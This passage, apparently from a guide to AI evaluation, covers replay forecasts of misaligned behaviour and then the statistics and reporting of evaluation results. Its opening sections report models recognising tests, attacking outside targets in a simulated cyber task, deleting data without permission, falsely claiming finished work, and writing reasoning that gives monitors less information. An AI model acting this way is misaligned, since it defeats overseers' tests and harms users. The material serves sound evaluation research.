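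Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be fake, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, these figures are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

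#### A newer model in the same kind of replay

Results for GPT-6 Astra also weaken the claim that replay keeps a model from recognizing a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks through the model before release, and its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions.

OpenAI points out that several models produced the original sessions, so the comparison isn't like for like. It puts more weight on the 42.6% result from the realism test. It also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated sessions. The clearest check would be to compare Astra's awareness in replay with its awareness in real work after release.

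The replay found 34 serious problems with Astra, such as deleting data without permission, and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of awareness of being tested, the gap was slightly larger. That suggests that stated awareness didn't produce Astra's better result, but unstated awareness could have.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

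Predictions from replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance but still useful given that the conversations are two or three years old.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports results with two older models added. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell rare problems from common ones, but not to tell whether a rate had doubled.

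The errors were much larger for the six behaviours most tied to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Outsiders also can't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, and without it the grader can't tell a lie from a mistake for some kinds of deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment behaviours from 3.6 to 4.0. Errors increased most in the forecasts for concealed uncertainty, where they were about three times as large.

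Public data allows one comparison that private logs don't. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973.

This close agreement is surprising, because Petri stages dangerous situations while WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. If so, neither ranking is strong evidence about rare and serious failures. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it might score other OpenAI models too highly. A second OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking, but the two judges could share that bias.

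### What replay can miss

Replay is a poor way to look for rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations, then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. That works only if someone can guess which conversations are risky.

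Several of the graders also depend on the model writing down its reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and gives a monitor less information. Astra is also much better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed instructions such as alternating capital and small letters 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, if future models write down less, graders could detect deception less often even if the models deceive just as often.

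All the researchers on the main study work for OpenAI and tested a method OpenAI uses to decide on its own releases. OpenAI's models wrote the replies and graded them, and the conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. Preregistration limits how much a team can skew results in its own favor, but an outside auditor with access to the logs would be a stronger check.

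### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI first tried the method before a release with GPT-5.4. It called the effort a pilot and warned that changes in traffic and software made the estimates imperfect. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the software so much that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. A developer that keeps improving its method may never learn how accurate the previous version was unless it also keeps that version running.

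The GPT-5.6 system card suggests that the set-up has improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This checks only the set-up, not the forecast for a new model. OpenAI also tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of behaviours tested, so about one in ten behaviours with no real change would appear to have changed.

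The same system card partially checks replay's predictions for coding work. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's internal monitoring then showed increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the match is weaker evidence that replay can forecast a model's behavior before it is used.

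No other developer seems to have published a comparable test on its own logs. The nearest outside evidence is probably Nubank's work, which used invented customers instead of replayed conversations. Alcobaça and colleagues also need less from their simulation, which only has to reveal differences large enough to affect a decision. They leave smaller or unclear differences to a live trial. Nubank estimates that screening in simulation made its development and release cycle 4.8 times faster. OpenAI's results support a similar use, since replay was better at predicting the direction of large changes than at beating the old rates on average.

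### Releasing in stages and watching afterwards

A developer can also learn how a model behaves through a staged release, in which only a few people use it at first. This is realistic because the tools work and customers react to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, held at the US government's request, with general release planned for the following weeks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI at first restricted its use even among its own staff.

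But the first users are rarely typical. Trusted partners probably don't try to trick the model as often as the public will, and OpenAI warns that its internal coding traffic differs from its customers' work. A small trial also finds few rare failures. If the broadband company sends 1,000 conversations to a new agent, a failure that happens once in 2,000 conversations probably won't appear.

Monitoring after release covers all users, including those who use the model in new ways. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on all GPT-6 Astra traffic that involves tools, both inside and outside the company. For internal traffic, the system alerts staff who can stop the work. But monitoring often detects harm only as it happens or afterwards, and it depends on much the same graders and readable reasoning as replay does.

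Findings from monitoring can improve later tests. After incidents with an agent built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. It gives no figures, but the approach makes sense because each test starts from something that happened.

If the broadband company is launching its first agent, it has no earlier agent's conversations to replay. It could start with chats between customers and staff, although people may write differently to a machine. Then it could give the agent a small share of live conversations, with staff approving every refund. It should also build the refund rule into the payment software, so that the software blocks an improper refund even if a customer tricks the agent in a way too rare to appear in any of these tests.

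## How to calculate the uncertainty of an evaluation result

The broadband company's model answered 450 of 500 billing questions correctly. On a different 500 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored slightly more or less than 90%. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a test marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

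The "95%" means that if the company repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. In Perrett and colleagues' test of 20 scripts written by ChatGPT Codex 5.2, nearly all the working scripts produced "95%" intervals that contained the right answer less than 95% of the time. An interval also has to be narrow enough to be useful. One of the scripts came close to 95%, but its intervals averaged 75 billion standard deviations wide.

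The simple formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. Three of those 20 scripts failed to run, a failure rate of 15%. The formula gives an interval from −0.6% to 30.6%, but a failure rate can't be negative. An exact method based on binomial probabilities gives 3.2% to 37.9%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply these textbook methods to language model tests, where researchers had mostly ignored them. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. This is only roughly true of the billing test, because staff wrote its questions from memory.

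### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the staff took 50 customer accounts and wrote ten questions about each. If the model misreads the tariff on one account, it may get several of the ten wrong at once. Ten questions about one account therefore reveal less than ten questions about ten accounts. For groups of equal size, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

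where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The standard error rises from 1.34 to 2.24 points, and the interval widens to between 85.6% and 94.4%. The 500 questions are worth about 179 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. MGSM, a mathematics test, asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. For one of Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points treating all 2,500 items as independent, and 1.62 points grouping the translations of each question. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same question. Grouping the questions by passage multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

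Since the correction varies so much, the tester should calculate it from the results. Miller's formula also works for groups of different sizes:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. When the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the sum is positive and the interval widens.

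### Repeated runs, prompts and scaffolds

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The company could run the test ten times and collect 5,000 answers, but it can't use n = 5,000 in the first formula, because it still has only 500 questions.

How much the extra runs help depends on which of NIST's two kinds of accuracy the company wants to know: accuracy on the test's own questions or accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Suppose the model always gets 430 of the billing questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is 90%, with these standard errors:

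| What the company wants to know | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 500 questions | 0.63 points | 0.20 points |
| Accuracy on all questions of this kind | 1.34 points | 1.20 points |

For the first row, only the 40 unpredictable questions cause uncertainty, and repeated runs average it out. For the second, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which no number of reruns can change. Miller writes the variance for the wider population as

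variance of the score = (V + W / K) / n

where V is the variation in accuracy between questions, W the average variation between answers to the same question, and K the number of runs. In the billing example, V is 0.07 and W is 0.02. Reruns help more when W is larger. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, four runs halve the variance, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

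Real agents show a similar mixture. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction and estimates both kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models. These regressions treat each question's difficulty as a draw from a population, and they are closely related to the item response models used in adaptive tests. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider population of questions than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions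 about how difficulty varies, which testers can partly check against the data.

The analysis can also show where a score's uncertainty comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question on the table problems. Rerunning the same questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on "Formal Fallacies".

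Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are, reduces randomness but also changes what the test measures. Miller therefore advises against it unless the deployed system will use the same setting. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between one-third and 1. Its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, which raises its accuracy to 75%.

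Scores also vary with the prompt and scaffold, and rerunning one set-up doesn't measure that variation. Suppose the company tries five wordings of the model's instructions and gets scores of 86%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 94%. The lowest and highest scores fall outside the original interval of 87.4% to 92.6%. If the company will deploy the wording that scored 90%, the other scores hardly matter. But if it wants to report the model's performance under any sensible wording, it has to include the spread between wordings in the uncertainty. The same applies to scaffolds, which made model rankings much less reliable in Hardy and colleagues' study of agent runs.

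*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, tested the same prompts in different modalities, with and without search, and over repeated runs. Its statistical model gave each prompt its own baseline, so repeated answers to one prompt didn't count as independent evidence.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model, B, answers 440 of the same 500 questions correctly, 10 fewer than the first model, A.

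| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 420 | 30 |
| A wrong | 20 | 30 |

The 450 questions on which they had the same result don't favour either model. A was right alone on 30 and B on 20, so A leads by 10 out of 500, or 2 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 1.41 points

which gives an interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Because this includes zero, the test doesn't establish that A is better. It doesn't show that they are equally good either, since A could be ahead by almost 5 points.

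If the company ignored the pairing and combined the two models' separate standard errors, it would get a standard error of 1.98 points instead of 1.41. Pairing reduces the standard error because the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats software package, recommends paired comparisons with an interval on the difference for the same reason.

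Checking whether two separate intervals overlap can hide a real difference. Suppose A still scores 90%, answering 20 questions correctly that B misses, while B answers 4 correctly that A misses. B then scores 86.8%, and the separate intervals overlap, but the paired interval for A's lead runs from 1.3 to 5.1 points.

A model's lead over another is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the test contains. In an invented example, Miller compares two models called Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a 5,000-question mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a 164-question coding test and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test. Of the three leads, only Galleon's is statistically significant.

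The company can calculate in advance how many questions it needs:

n = 7.85 × D / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and D is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For models A and B, D is about 0.1, so the company would need about 1,950 questions to detect a 2-point lead reliably. With 500 questions, it can reliably detect only leads of about 4 points or more.

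Comparing many models makes false positives more likely. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and at the 5% significance level about two of those pairs would appear to differ. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and labels the others exploratory. The correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

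### When no failures appear

If the company runs 1,000 simulated conversations and the agent never issues a forbidden refund, the first formula gives a standard error of zero. That would mean complete certainty, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. The chance that a failure with rate r never appears in n independent trials is

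(1 − r)^n

Setting this to 5% gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For 1,000 trials the upper limit is about 0.3%, so a test with no failures is still compatible with 300 forbidden refunds in 100,000 conversations. To support a claim that failures occur less than once in 10,000 conversations, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The 0.3% is an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which could be zero. This limit assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 conversations were 20 runs each of 50 scenarios, and the agent's behaviour never varied within a scenario, the company would have only 50 independent results and the limit would be 5.8%.

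### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The company can correct a failure rate for the grader's mistakes if it knows two things:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes.

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

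Suppose the grader flags 10% of the agent's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true failure rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 588 would be real failures, and the grader would catch 529 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 471 of the 9,412 acceptable answers, so almost half of the 1,000 flagged answers would be acceptable.

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, so the interval should include their uncertainty. Suppose staff marked 250 answers by hand and found that the grader passed 190 of 200 acceptable ones and flagged 45 of 50 failures. If the grader then flagged 10% of 500 test answers, an approximate interval for the true failure rate runs from 1.3% to 10.5%. Ignoring the grader's mistakes would give an interval of 7.4% to 12.6%, which is narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 5.9%.

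Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because acceptable answers are so common. Marking more of them by hand would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than marking more failures. The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in the full test as in the hand-marked sample. If it is more lenient towards one model's style of writing, each model needs its own correction. If the grader flagged only 4% of all answers, less than the 5% of acceptable answers it is expected to flag wrongly, the formula would give a negative failure rate. The company could then conclude only that failures were too rare for this grader to measure.

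### METR's time horizon

These problems combine in METR's time-horizon estimates. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). This estimate is a good worked example because METR has examined how its assumptions affect it.

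METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that it calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the old one. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within them and attempts at each task. It refits the curve, records the horizon and repeats the process many times. Drawing whole families matters for the same reason as grouping the billing questions by account, since the roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families.

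The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. Few tasks were long enough to show where Opus 4.6 would start to fail, so some resampled tests put hardly any upper limit on its horizon. METR had already said that the upper end of the interval for the previous model, Opus 4.5, reflected a shortage of long tasks and probably not the model's ability. In January, METR (2026) had tried to reduce the problem by expanding the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

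Wide as it is, the interval covers only the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts. METR's checks found several other influences on the estimate:

- **The shape of the curve.** Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too flat, so it took longer to fall to 50%.
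- **A few public tasks.** Without the tasks whose details are public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the difference shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.
- **The human times.** METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to 60%.

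All of these changes tend to lower the estimate, but most leave it inside the published interval. By contrast, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

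The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task any one model can handle.

### What no interval contains

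*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chance variation between similar cases from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Standard errors measure the first kind. Four common sources of the second kind can make a result wrong without widening its interval.

The test may measure the wrong construct. The billing interval describes accuracy when someone has already looked up the account, so it can't show whether the agent would ask for a missing account number. Time horizons have a related problem, because equal increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon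 to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The population may also shift, as in the earlier example, where refund questions are more common among customers than in the test. If the model gets 94% of 450 routine questions and 54% of 50 refund questions right, it scores 90% on the test. But a third of customers write about refunds, so its accuracy with customers would be only about 81%, well below both intervals calculated earlier.

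The same concern applies to METR's tasks, which are more clearly specified than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they are a commentator's calculation and depend partly on converting a benchmark index into METR-style horizons. But even a much smaller gap could put the horizon on real work outside a confidence interval calculated only from METR's tasks.

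Elicitation is weak when testers don't get the best performance the model is capable of, perhaps because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little time. This usually makes the model look less capable than it is, so a low score with a narrow interval may give false reassurance about a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. METR tries to prevent weak elicitation by choosing a scaffold on a small set of development tasks before it runs the main test. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, also covers elicitation experiments.

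Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent recognised 600 of the 1,000 simulated conversations as tests and would never issue a forbidden refund in those. The absence of forbidden refunds in the other 400 is then the only evidence about how it would treat real customers, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.75%. This assumes that those 400 were as likely to lead to a forbidden refund as the other 600 would have been if unrecognised. If the agent recognised all 1,000, the test would set no useful limit.

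Adding more questions like the original ones doesn't solve any of these problems. With 50,000 questions in total, the company's interval would narrow to between 89.7% and 90.3%. If accuracy with real customers is 81%, the company would be more confident in an estimate that is still 9 percentage points too high.

### Bounds and scenarios

The company can still express this uncertainty as a range. Suppose staff read a sample of real messages and find that 20% are of kinds the test leaves out, such as photographs of bills or questions about two accounts at once. If the model is 90% accurate on the remaining 80%, those messages contribute 72 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The other 20% could add from 0 to 20 points, so overall accuracy lies between 72% and 92%. Including the sampling uncertainty from the grouped questions widens the range to about 68% to 96%.

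These bounds are wide because they rest on no assumption about the untested messages. The company can narrow them by stating one. If staff assume that the model would handle between 50% and 80% of those messages correctly, the estimated overall accuracy is between 82% and 88%, before accounting for sampling uncertainty. Anyone who finds the assumption too generous can redo the calculation with a different one.

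When several things could go wrong together, separate scenarios are easier to follow than a single range:

| Scenario | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real messages resemble the test | 90% |
| A third of messages are about refunds | 81% |
| As above, but a fifth of all messages are of untested kinds and the model gets half of those right | 75% |

The table doesn't show how likely each scenario is, and the company may have no data to calculate this from. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range of probabilities based on the assessor's judgment. An assessor who can't justify saying that a model has a 40% chance of giving inaccurate information might say that the chance is between 25% and 50%. Wilson and colleagues also recommend stating whether the knowledge behind the range is strong, moderate or weak. A supplier and a customer could reasonably choose different ranges.

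More data can also replace some of the judgment. Suppose staff mark the model's answers to 100 randomly chosen messages of the untested kinds and find 60 correct. The company's estimate of overall accuracy becomes 84%, with an interval of about 80% to 88%, if its 80/20 split between tested and untested messages is right. Marking those 100 answers narrows the range far more than adding another 500 questions of the old kind would.

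## What a faithful evaluation report must state

The broadband company now estimates that its model would answer 84% of customers' messages correctly, with an interval of about 80% to 88%. That estimate combines 500 questions staff wrote from memory, 100 real messages they marked by hand, and an assumption about how common each kind of message is. A manager who sees only "84%" can't check any of this, so a faithful report gives readers enough information to check its conclusion and disagree with it.

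### Working back from the decision

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) proposes a form called the Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record. Each record covers one version of a product, one claim about it and one decision. The writer starts with the decision, because evidence that justifies one action may not justify another. One verified case of a forbidden refund is enough reason for a company to fix its refund rule, however rare the failure is. To choose between two models, the company needs results for both under the same conditions. A launch also requires evidence about the complete agent, its customers and whatever will catch its mistakes.

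The report should state its claim in exact words, and the decision it informs determines what that claim should be. For example, "answers at least 90% of billing messages correctly without help from staff" is better than "handles billing queries well", which almost no result could refute.

Next, the report must describe the exact system tested, including the model's name, instructions, tools, permissions and staff approvals, since all of these affect what happens to customers. If engineers raise the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500, the model is the same but each mistake can cost ten times as much.

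Test conditions can determine what a result appears to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct option per question. The test's makers later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but most readers couldn't have known that the easier one might hide an improvement.

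The report must give the number of successes and attempts, any missing runs and an interval for the result. It must also state what the testers checked, because an agent may say it made a refund when it didn't. Palia and colleagues point out that the record of the tool call isn't proof either, since it shows only what the agent requested and what the tool replied. Someone has to look at the account to confirm the refund, and compare the refund with the customer's identity and the company's rules to confirm that it was allowed.

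A report's assumptions can change its result by far more than its interval suggests. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a language model's rankings of equally qualified job applicants, comparing white men's CVs with Black men's. Under a common legal rule of thumb, a selection is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that rule, 55.4% of the rankings were unfair, with an interval from 54.1% to 56.7%. With a cut-off of two-thirds, which also has a statistical justification, the share fell to 20.7%.

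The report should also state what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether the testers wrote this down before they saw the results. Otherwise, a company that hoped for 90% and got 84% can decide afterward that 80% was good enough. Writing the conditions down lets readers see any later changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Readers could discount OpenAI's revised forecasts for GPT-5.4 because the company had recorded the original ones.

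Finally, a report must state when its conclusion expires. Events are easier to justify than a date, which would be partly arbitrary because Thomas and colleagues found that forecasts from old test results got steadily worse with age, with no natural cut-off. The billing result should lapse when the supplier updates the model, the company changes its tariffs, or customers start sending new kinds of message.

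### Four bases of inference

A conclusion's basis of inference is the kind of evidence behind it and the assumptions that link that evidence to the claim. Most cases fall into one of four grades.

| Basis | Billing example | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in deployment | Staff check 1,000 of the agent's real conversations from its first month | Later customers and software will be similar, and staff notice the mistakes |
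| Measured on a sample of deployment-like cases | The complete agent answers 300 messages drawn at random from the inbox, using a copy of the accounts database | All of that, and customers write to an agent as they wrote to staff, and the copy behaves like the real database |
| Extrapolated from a different setting | The model answers 450 of 500 written questions correctly | Accuracy on tidy questions, with account details supplied, carries over to real messages |
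| Expert judgment | The head of billing expects the agent to handle between 50% and 80% of photographed bills | That person's experience is a good guide to how this software will behave |

The Swedish mammography trial belongs in the top row, OpenAI's replays of real conversations in the second, and Microsoft's simulated patients in the third.

The grades rank how directly the evidence bears on the claim, not how good the work is. Forty live conversations with last year's agent may be a worse guide than 300 inbox messages answered by the current one. Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that a careful assessment with little data deserves a "weak" rating for strength of knowledge, but may still be better work than one with more data and hidden assumptions.

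Each claim in a report and each major part of a calculation needs its own grade. Of the company's 84%, 72 points come from the kinds of message its written questions cover and 12 from the kinds they leave out. Staff measured the 12 points on real messages, but the 72 are extrapolated from the written questions. The company should therefore label the whole estimate as extrapolated, even though its most recent data came from the inbox.

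An extrapolation also needs an argument, which Palia and colleagues call evidence transfer. The writer lists what is the same in the test and in use, what differs, and why the differences shouldn't affect the result. For the billing agent, one difference is that the real refund tool replies more slowly. If the writer has no good reason to think the delay is harmless, the company should test the agent with the delay, or limit its claim to what the agent does with an instant reply.

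### Three proposals compared

The Decision-Relevance Record is the newest of three detailed proposals for what a report should contain. The oldest is the STREAM standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote with advice from 23 outside experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For each of its 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version and one point for meeting the fuller version. All the information has to be in the developer's own report, so a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper earns no points.

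Evaluators have rarely kept up with forms they had to fill in by hand, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects existing information on models, benchmarks and test runs, then shows readers what is missing. The software also traces each score to its source. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

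| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Decision-Relevance Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model versions and active safeguards | Standardised model name and some settings | The whole product, including tools, permissions and staff approvals |
| Claim and decision | Risk conclusion and its effect on the developer's actions | What the benchmark measures and is for; no decision | Exact claim, one decision, the alternatives and who decides |
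| Conditions | Prompts, tools, limits and grading | Flags missing settings | Real or simulated users and tools, retries, differences from deployment |
| Result | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs | Score, with a flag if different sources disagree | Successes, attempts, missing runs, intervals |
| Basis of inference | How much each source of evidence counted | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Argument for transfer from the test to the product |
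| Limitations | Gaps between test and threat; disagreements among staff | Main caveat and known risks of the benchmark | What the evidence doesn't establish |
| What would change the conclusion | Required, with a statement on whether anyone registered it in advance | A link to any preregistration | Decision rule, and what would have to change to alter the decision |
| Expiry | Forecast for the next 3 to 6 months | Whether the benchmark or model is still current | Review date and events that trigger a new test |

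STREAM requires the most detail about how a test was run and which results would have led to a different conclusion. In one of its sample answers, an invented developer lists five warning signs, such as the model beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and states that any three would have raised the model's risk rating. STREAM also requires developers to state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release. A reader would reasonably trust a two-day review less than a two-month review, even if both reached the same conclusion.

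Evaluation Cards require the least work from evaluators and can cover thousands of models. But software that collects public scores has no information about what a particular buyer is deciding.

For the broadband company, the Record fits best because it covers a whole product. The writer has to classify the evidence as supporting, partially supporting, not supporting or contradicting the claim, or as indeterminate. The writer can also enter "not assessed" in a field, or give "insufficient evidence" as the outcome of the decision. If the form offered only "pass" and "fail", the writer would be more likely to guess. Palia and colleagues offer the Record as an untested proposal. The company could also state whether the testers registered in advance what would change their conclusion, an item in STREAM that the Record doesn't spell out.

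### What official guidance requires

In the United States, the main guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, though NIST also sought comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers, who have to use the reports. The international guidance from NAAIMES explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

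The European Union goes further for a small group of companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter's lead writers assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply by other means, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

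A developer that follows the code gives the EU's AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must include all the test results needed to understand the risks, how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

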